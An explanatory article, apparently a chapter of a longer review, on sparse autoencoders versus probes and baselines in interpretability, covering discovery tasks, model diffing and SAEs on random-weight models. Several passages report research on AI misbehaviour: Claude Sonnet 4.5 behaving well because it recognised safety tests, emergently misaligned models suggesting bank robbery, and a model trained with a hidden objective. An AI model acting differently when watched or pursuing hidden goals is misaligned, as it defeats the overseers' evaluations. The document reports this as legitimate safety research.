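Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay with their SAEs or with the idea behind the test. The SAEs may have learned some relevant concepts poorly or missed them, in which case better training might help. The dictionary may also represent spurious patterns just as well as real signs of harm, so that training a sparse probe would not favor the real signs. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not make a good sparse probe. What counts as harmful also depends on the values of the people who label the data, but if the concept were very vague, the ordinary probe's success would be surprising.

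In hindsight, the researchers were no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. A reader of the post suggested predicting from part of a prompt whether the model will refuse, a test that would not depend on people's definition of harm. Smith and colleagues thought the cause of the SAEs' failure mattered less for practical purposes. A linear probe could find a useful direction for an important task and their SAEs could not, which they thought counted against SAEs as a tool.

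### Latents that are active too often

The post also describes a flaw in how researchers measure SAE quality. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often seem uninterpretable, yet they hardly affect the usual interpretability score, which is an average over latents. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score sᵢ by its frequency fᵢ, the share of tokens on which it is active:

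weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Suppose an SAE has 9,900 readable latents, which score 0.9 and are each active on 0.01% of tokens, and 100 unreadable latents, which score 0.1 and are each active on half of all tokens. The ordinary average score is 0.89. But a typical token activates about 50 unreadable latents and only one readable one, so the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.12.

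The L0 penalty allows this because it depends only on the sum of the frequencies. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens cost as much as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so the penalty takes the form

λ Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where f₀ sets how frequent a latent must be before the new term dominates. With f₀ = 0.1, the even pair costs 0.4λ and the uneven pair 0.56λ.

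The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents with only a small loss in reconstruction, and it tended to raise the weighted interpretability score. The researchers were unsure whether it was an improvement, because the penalty may only split an unreadable latent into several rarer ones, and some of the lost latents may have represented something real. They had not tested the new SAEs on steering or probing.

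### The decision

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and exploring other directions, while keeping SAEs as one of their tools. They found their own results disheartening but did not think these alone justified the change. They also cited AxBench, as well as the study of 113 datasets and work in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found that linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes.

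Most of the SAE successes the researchers knew of involved niche or contrived tasks. A single failure is weak evidence against SAEs, since it isn't clear which tasks suit them best. But the researchers argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines.

The Google DeepMind team suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely. The team still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling model behavior, and did not think that everyone should stop working on them. They also admitted that fixable flaws are hard to tell apart from fundamental ones.

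The team advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to spend much less time improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more time understanding what limits SAEs in practice. One encouraging example was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest and seems to reduce feature absorption. The team said it might return to SAE research if researchers made significant progress on the core problems.

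A Google DeepMind hiring post that comes before the March post in the team's list of updates also favors simple techniques like probing over SAEs. It adds that the team should choose another problem if no method based on a model's internals beats changing the system prompt.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider change of direction. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now chose problems it considered important for making artificial general intelligence go well. It would try the simplest methods first and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal.

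SAEs are one of its main cautionary examples. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had reduced their reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or how much a given reduction helped. The error also showed no signs of going away. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, which fits the finding that reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent.

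The team now considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, but recommends building a dataset to study a known concept. Its leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior in safety tests because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier.

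The team acknowledges Goodfire's filter for personal information as a counterexample. It also concedes that judging research by such tasks may miss unpredictable breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but said they had lost to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" for detecting or manipulating a known concept.

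### Probes in Gemini and a new set of SAEs

In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini, its main language model, for misuse. They also found that existing probes generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, and designed new kinds to fix this. The score of 0.999 on harmful requests therefore does not guarantee that linear probes will perform well when the data changes in other ways.

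The team has also kept releasing SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations, so that researchers can trace how a model reaches an answer. According to the announcement, fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority for the team, but it hopes others will find them useful.

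*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the experiments from March. The researchers started with SAEs for the base models and fine-tuned them on chat models' own replies. With a strong version of the frequency penalty, they could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They released the SAEs because many researchers had begun using SAEs to study complex behavior in several steps, and they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". One open problem they list is finding downstream tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. Their own evaluations rely mainly on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability scores, even though the team blamed its slow progress in 2024 on using reconstruction and sparsity as its guide.

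Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page describes SAEs as a kind of microscope that can break activations down into "the underlying concepts". The team was less confident in March 2025, when it doubted that SAEs capture such concepts.

Smith and Nanda have since supervised a project that uses SAEs to analyze collections of text, for example by finding differences between datasets. The newest entries in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, from mid-2026, are about fine-tuning, models that recognize when they are being tested, and AI agents that look for differences between models. None has a title about SAE methods. Anthropic, which had done much to popularize SAEs, later reported a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from breaking models down into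 interpretable components to work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

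## The reply that SAEs are for finding unknown concepts

Unlike linear probes and difference-in-means, an SAE doesn't need a named concept, and its latents include candidate concepts that researchers didn't specify. The critiques of early 2025 mostly didn't test this use, because their main tests began with a named concept, such as harmful requests or rental services. In an exchange that Marks copied under Google DeepMind's post, Tom McGrath of Goodfire called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that finding unknown unknowns remained promising, but he considered this a weaker claim than the original hope that SAEs would also represent those concepts crisply and break activations down completely.

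### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalized this defense. They sorted earlier results by whether the concept was the task's input or its output. In AxBench and the study of 113 datasets, the researchers chose a concept and then tried to detect it or steer towards it. Attempts to make a model forget what it knows about a subject such as biosecurity also started with a chosen concept. SAEs did poorly on all of these tasks.

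The two main successes on their list begin without a concept chosen in advance. One is a search for whatever makes people click on a headline. The other is Anthropic's study of the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. After the model finished the first line of a couplet, which ended in "it", one active latent represented words that rhyme with "it" and another represented "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it. A latent for animals in general could not have shown this.

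Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. People understand surprise, for example, but few would know that headlines that mention it get more clicks.

This reply attributes the poor results on known concepts to the fact that SAEs lose information, while models are trained to follow prompts. But probes and prompts are poorly suited to listing the concepts that meet some condition, such as predicting clicks. An SAE narrows the endless range of possible concepts to a list that a computer can search.

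A latent's errors also matter less in discovery. Suppose a latent labelled "surprise" is inactive on half of all surprising headlines. It is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea of testing whether surprise is linked to clicks. A language model can then mark every headline for surprise, and the researcher can test this without using the SAE again.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results that Peng and colleagues discuss, but the evidence that SAEs are useful for finding unknown concepts is thinner. Movva and Peng also led the headline study, and the paper cites no rival method for the poem study, which used close relatives of SAEs. The discovery of the punctuation flaw in the dataset of ChatGPT's writing doesn't fit the distinction neatly, because an ordinary probe revealed the flaw too. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will also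 become useful for known concepts. They acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts.

### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The headline study has the most thorough comparison with other discovery methods. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as clicks. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and they train a small SAE on these lists. They then predict the outcome from the latents using a regression with an L1 penalty, which they adjust until exactly 20 latents have nonzero coefficients. GPT-4o labels each of these latents by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and each label becomes a hypothesis. Because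 this SAE is trained on embeddings of whole texts, its latents describe the texts, and their success is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the features a language model uses.

A latent may predict the outcome well while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the labelled concept is present, and let Y be the outcome, between 0 and 1. The latent's predictive strength is

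S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

and S(Ẑ) is the same for the label. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Z = 0), P(Ẑ = 0))

where precision and recall measure how well the label matches the latent. Suppose that the latent and the label each apply to 5% of headlines and that S(Z) is 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the limit is about 0.05, so the label keeps a strength of at least 0.15. If both are 0.80, the limit is 0.21, and the label may predict nothing. The labels in the experiments had an average F1 of 0.84, so the proof alone guarantees little. Movva and colleagues therefore tested every hypothesis on new texts.

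They compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses about clicks on headlines, 20 about ratings in restaurant reviews and 20 about the party of speakers in the US Congress. The table shows how many were statistically significant, along with the time and cost of running each method on the speeches.

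| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 min | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 905 min | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 min | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 575 min | $11.02 |

A hypothesis counted as significant only if it predicted the outcome on new texts after the regression accounted for the method's other 19 hypotheses. This test penalizes hypotheses that repeat each other. Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They found 23 of the SAE's 30 both helpful and interpretable, compared with 7 of BERTopic's 11, the next highest number.

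The methods were closer in how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome, and HypoGeniC did slightly better than the SAE on reviews. Movva and colleagues object that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses about reviews, such as disappointment with the meal, merely restate the rating. But the SAE's list has a similar weakness: six of its 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern bad staff or service. HypoGeniC also used the weaker GPT-4o mini to propose hypotheses, while the SAE method used GPT-4o.

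The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* includes a test, suggested by the conference's reviewers, of what the SAE itself contributes. When the researchers skipped the SAE and selected 20 entries directly from the embeddings, 30 of the 60 hypotheses were significant. That was still more than any rival method produced, so the rest of the procedure explains part of the result. With the SAE, 45 were significant, and the average F1 of the labels rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Prediction hardly improved, with an average score of 0.706 without the SAE and 0.717 with it. The SAE mainly added a wider variety of hypotheses that people could read.

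Some of the hypotheses were new. Economists had already listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, and counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger SAE run raised the AUROC to 0.74. The economists' list included "oil companies" as a phrase typical of Democrats. The corresponding SAE hypothesis specified criticism of oil companies, whereas a count of the phrase includes approving mentions too.

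### Comparing models by what they write

Researchers have also used SAEs to find how one model's answers differ from another's. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project supervised by Smith and Nanda, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the answers through a Llama model and recorded which of its SAE's 65,536 latents were active in each. They treated the latents whose frequencies differed most between the two models' answers as candidate differences, which a language model then summarized. As a baseline, a language model compared the answers directly, then summarized or grouped the differences it found.

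On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences and cost between an eighth and half as much. One finding was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Jiang and colleagues also hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Pairs of latents that were often active together revealed the combinations. The language model did not find them reliably, and its success depended on the order of the texts.

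The same approach worked on the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematical problems contained "I hope it is correct". The language model baseline did not find this pattern. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and even used it on some programming questions. Tulu's developers already knew of the phrase, because they had put it in their formatting instructions for the model that generated the data.

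The advantage in comparing models did not last. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language model baseline and compared it with an adapted version of the SAE method. Nanda was an author of both papers. The new study also criticizes the measure behind the earlier result, the difference in how often two models show a behavior. If f is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears more strongly in one answer than the other, and a is the share of those where the hypothesis names the right model, the difference is

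f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

A behavior scores 0.10 if it separates 10% of the pairs and always points to the right model, or if it separates every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported the two rates, f and a, separately on 500 new prompts.

The two methods were about equal on both measures and on how interesting language models rated their hypotheses. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, when a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model reported that the new version organized information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. On a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average instead of 496).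 Neither method detected that another model had been fine-tuned to assume its users were women, because the assumption hardly showed in its answers. An SAE applied to that model's own activations might have detected the assumption, but the study compared only methods that analyze outputs.

SAEs may do better when the interesting difference is rare. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) built pairs of collections of US congressional bills that differed in six topics, and tested how well each method recovered the differences in three of those topics. The table shows how closely each method's hypotheses matched the true differences, where 1 is a perfect match.

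| Method | Target topics as common as the others | Target topics rare |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with the topics given | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| SAE, ordinary selection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| SAE, selection within topics | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random reference | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Oracle reference | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Prompting failed when the target topics were rare, but ordinary SAE selection was also barely better than random. The large improvement came from comparing bills only with others on the same topic and giving rare topics more weight. Xu and colleagues could add this correction easily because an SAE turns every text into a fixed set of numbers, which standard statistical methods can use.

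### Persona features in misaligned models

OpenAI's best-known use of an SAE for discovery was to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code, or on bad advice in a single area such as car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one such model suggested robbing a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what had changed inside GPT-4o.

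They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had increased. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Several of the others were for sarcasm. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified them, which made the model misbehave in general, as these characters do.

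Evidence from other models also supports the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

However, the main text of OpenAI's paper gives no scores for a rival method. Wang and colleagues write only that they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler approaches. One obvious rival is the difference between the mean activations of the original and misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which independently trained misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, so a simple difference might well have found something similar. That difference would not have provided separate latents for toxicity and sarcasm,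 though someone could have looked for texts that score high on it. OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models also sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, so a person who read it might have thought of the same explanation.

The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehavior, had prompts that elicited it and could detect it with a language model. They also ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100. This is closer to a search for unknown problems, but someone would still have to recognize the important latents among the hundred, and the steering test works only if the investigator knows what behavior to measure.

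### What a good baseline implies

In the exchange under Google DeepMind's post, Marks draws two possible lessons from cases where a simple method matches an SAE. The first is that the task may have been easier than it looked, so the SAE's success was weak evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The second is that tasks where interpretability beats other methods may be rarer than researchers had hoped, which counts against the whole field. He thinks the weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline.

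His first example is an auditing game at Anthropic, in which researchers tried to uncover the hidden objective of a model trained to have one. SAEs had seemed valuable there, but semantic search proved a good baseline. It finds passages whose meaning is close to a query, so an investigator can search the training data for suspicious material without looking inside the model. Marks draws almost entirely the second lesson from this, because training data turned out to be easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realized. By contrast, when ordinary probes found the same spurious correlations as SAEs, he thought this mostly shifted credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

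The third example uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from professors on data in which gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier could rely on gender. People then read the labels of the SAE latents the classifier used, and the researchers switched off those related to gender. This technique, called SHIFT, improved the classifier's performance on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated.

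*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to show that SAEs are useful. In the post, deleting gendered words from the biased biographies before training a probe gave 92.7% accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. Both figures come from a single random seed, so deletion is not necessarily better than unbiased data, but it clearly removed most of the bias. Marks accepts that the result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases.

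When an obvious method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, he thinks researchers should almost always draw the second lesson. He counts linear probes as such a method if people use them only as classifiers and never examine their directions. By this standard, Google DeepMind's result on harmful requests is evidence against interpretability in general, not just SAEs. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind largely agreed and had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

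### After the concept has a name

The distinction between known and unknown concepts holds best at the start of an investigation, when no one has yet identified concepts to label. Even then, a supervised method can help if the outcome has labels. For example, a probe can learn to separate clicked headlines from ignored ones without anyone first identifying surprise as a relevant concept. But the probe's single direction may mix many concepts. In the test without an SAE, Movva and colleagues also trained a 20-unit network to predict the outcome, and its units were harder to describe than the SAE's latents (an average F1 of 0.64 against 0.84). SAEs therefore have an advantage over other numerical methods in discovering concepts, at least on those three datasets.

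A language model that reads the texts is a stronger baseline, and it doesn't need a named concept either. On the evidence so far, SAEs are most useful when there is so much text that having a language model read it would be expensive, or when the pattern is rare. One person who replied to Marks compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often draw boundaries in odd places. The same person doubted whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

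Once a search has found a concept, the earlier comparisons on known concepts apply to it. Wang and colleagues suggest using latents as an early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still measured 0% misalignment. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had already found the concept that the latent detected. They could now collect examples and train a probe or compute a difference-in-means, but the paper's main text does not compare the latent with either as a warning signal.

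Marks also describes a case between the two categories, in which people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems and thinks most of the rest comes from cases like this. For instance, developers may want a model to give the answer it considers correct, not the one it expects a person to consider correct. If the two answers agree throughout the available data, no probe can learn the difference from that data, but an SAE might have a separate latent for each. Another participant questioned whether this would happen in practice, since developers could put the effort into creating better data instead. Bias in Bios can't resolve this question because gender shows up there in particular words, which anyone can delete, while a model's reason for choosing an answer may leave no such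 trace in the text.

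## SAEs trained on transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the latents often scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained models. Most of the random models' latents responded to one word or part of a word, so single words may explain many of the good interpretability scores that SAEs receive. Single words also mattered in Bias in Bios, where deleting a few gendered words was enough to solve a task that had seemed to require an understanding of the model's concepts.

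### A check borrowed from saliency maps

A score that measures what a network has learned should fall when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Heap and colleagues took this idea from research on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomized a classifier's weights and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps looked sensible because they resembled the outlines in the image, which don't depend on what the classifier has learned.

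Text also has its own structure. The word "vegetables" is fairly rare and nearly always means the same thing, so a latent that responds only to that word is easy to label, even in a model with random weights.

If SAEs get equal scores on trained and random models, they may have found only the structure of the text in both, or they may have found something the trained model learned that the score does not measure. Either way, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but only the first explanation would mean that the SAE had failed. Korznikov and colleagues later reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and randomizing parts of the SAE.

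### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions that differ in their weights and token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
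| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, matched to the learned weights | Learned |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, matched to the learned weights | Random, matched to the learned embeddings |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token appears |

"Matched" means the random numbers in each matrix have the same mean and variance as the learned ones. Training changes the size of a model's weights, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer. Without matching, a difference between the trained and random models might reflect only this change in scale. The matched versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did, especially in the total strength of the active latents in larger models.

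The control shows how latents score when they have nothing consistent to respond to. "Vegetables" enters the model as a new random vector each time it appears, instead of the same vector as in the other four versions, so the vector doesn't identify the word.

For each version, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries (262,144 for the largest model) and kept 32 of them active per token. The researchers scored 100 random latents from each SAE. The results were similar when they repeated parts of the study with ten times as much training text, other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and five random seeds.

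### How fuzzing and detection work

Both scores come from the labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the labels and acted as the judge. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes typical settings for this pipeline, in which the labelling model receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. The judge receives the label and 100 other excerpts, half of which activate the latent.

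Suppose a latent is active on the word "small" and is labeled "the word 'small'". In detection, the judge has to pick the excerpts that contain this word. In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked, and the judge only has to check whether the marked word is "small". Heap and colleagues report both scores as AUROCs. They mainly use fuzzing because Paulo and colleagues had found that it correlates with the original method, which takes more compute.

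Neither test measures whether a latent represents anything complex. A latent that responds to a single word is close to ideal for both, because a short label can describe it completely.

### Scores on trained and random models

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. Detection results were similar. Heap and colleagues published details of 16 randomly chosen latents from the trained model and 16 from step 0, with two per studied layer in each sample. These small samples have average fuzzing scores of 0.85 and 0.84, respectively.

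The explained variance of the SAE reconstructions was also similar for the trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. The same was true of cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of the reconstruction matches that of the original activation.

At 70 million parameters, the random versions had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores also rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The dictionary sizes fit this idea. The SAE for the smallest model has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the SAE for the largest has about five latents per vocabulary token.

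However, another of their experiments suggests that dictionary size is not the main reason. On the trained model with one billion parameters, they cut the SAE from 131,072 latents to 4,096 and the number active per token from 32 to four. Explained variance was much lower, but the interpretability scores hardly changed. The scores did get much worse in the later layers when the SAE was trained on only one million tokens.

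### Why loss recovered doesn't apply

Another common measure tests how well the language model works when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, define this loss recovered score as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss at predicting the next token, H* is its loss with the activation replaced by the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation replaced by zeros. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0 for a trained model, the score is (−7.6) / (−8.0) = 0.95, so the reconstruction preserves 95% of what the activation contributes to prediction.

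A model with random weights predicts badly whatever its activations are, so there is no performance to recover. If its normal loss is 10.90 and its loss with activations set to zero is 10.80, the score's denominator is only 0.10. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.86 then scores 0.6 and one with a loss of 10.88 scores 0.8, although the difference in loss is trivial. Heap and colleagues therefore consider this score meaningful only for the trained model.

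### Counting the tokens behind each latent

The researchers expected latents from random models to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the excerpts that activated the latent most and added up its activation on each distinct token t. If p_t is that token's share of the total, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. If half of a latent's activation falls on "Development" and a quarter each on "Authority" and "growth", its base-2 entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3. The values that Heap and colleagues list for individual latents all lie between 0 and 1, so they probably rescaled the entropies.

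Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low at every layer in random models. The published latents from the largest model show the same pattern. Each figure below averages only four latents, so small differences mean little.

| Layers | Fuzzing, trained | Fuzzing, step 0 | Entropy, trained | Entropy, step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 8 and 12 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
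| 16 and 20 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 24 and 28 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

In the last two layers of this sample, the step-0 latents had much better interpretability scores than the trained ones. A researcher who used these scores to choose between the two models would pick the untrained one.

Two example latents respond to a token's spelling regardless of its meaning. One step-0 latent at layer 28 was active on the token "old" in "44-year-old" and "age-old", but also in the names "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". Its entropy was 0 and its fuzzing score was 0.971. A latent from a re-randomized model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company.

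By contrast, a latent at layer 20 of the trained model was active on parts of the surnames of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy was 0.639, one of the highest in the sample, and its fuzzing score was 0.900. Other latents in the trained model also had both high entropy and a good score. In the random models, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its label usually predicted its activity.

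Some latents in the trained model may have scored badly because of poor labels. At layer 28, the published examples for one latent are all about the company Procter & Gamble, but its label describes "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words". The latent's fuzzing score was 0.713. EleutherAI found that open models such as Llama 3.1 were somewhat worse at writing and judging labels than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stronger model might therefore have given the trained latents an advantage, since it would have less room to improve the labels of latents that respond to a single word.

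A few labels from the random models are even harder to explain. One latent has the label "polite expressions of gratitude" and a fuzzing score of 0.946, but its examples are the letters "cou" in "couple" and in French words such as "parcourez". The published page may show the wrong label or examples. If it doesn't, a judge can score highly even with a wrong label. This might happen if the judge is given several excerpts together and detects that many have the same fragment marked.

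### What entropy leaves out

Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is. The control's latents, for example, had high entropy but no pattern that a label could capture. High entropy suggests an abstract concept only if the latent also has an accurate label.

Low entropy can be misleading too. A latent that activates on "bank" only when the word means the side of a river would have an entropy of 0, although it depends on context that a random model has not learned to use. Conversely, a latent for the word "security" could have a fairly high entropy, because a tokenizer may treat "Security", "security" and "SECURITY" as three different tokens. The measure works better for comparing whole SAEs than for judging individual latents.

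### Two explanations from a toy model

Heap and colleagues offer two reasons why an SAE can still find structure in the input to a transformer with random weights, even though those weights might be expected to scramble it beyond recovery.

The simplest is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few active features:

x = Dz + noise

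The columns of D are the features' directions, and z contains their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so each input still has the same few active features. For example, if the only active feature has direction (1, 1) and strength 3, then x is (3, 3). If W doubles the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, Wx is (6, −3), which is 3 × (2, −1). The feature has a new direction but the same strength, and an SAE can look for the new direction as easily as the old one.

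A transformer's layers apply nonlinear functions and mix information between tokens, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the original embedding remains part of the total. An SAE can learn to recognize a token as long as it has the same embedding every time it appears, even a random one. The control has no consistent embeddings, which probably explains why its latents scored no better than chance.

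The other possibility is that random layers make activations sparser than their input. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data in 256 dimensions from 512 features, about five of which were active at a time. With suitable settings, SAEs recovered these features almost perfectly. The researchers then passed this data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, through a small two-layer random network. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs and measured how much variance each SAE explained at a given level of sparsity.

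Before the inputs passed through the random network, SAEs needed far less activity to represent the artificial data than to represent the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because even the noise had become fairly easy to represent sparsely. Word vectors from GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. This suggests that random layers can create some of the sparsity that an SAE finds.

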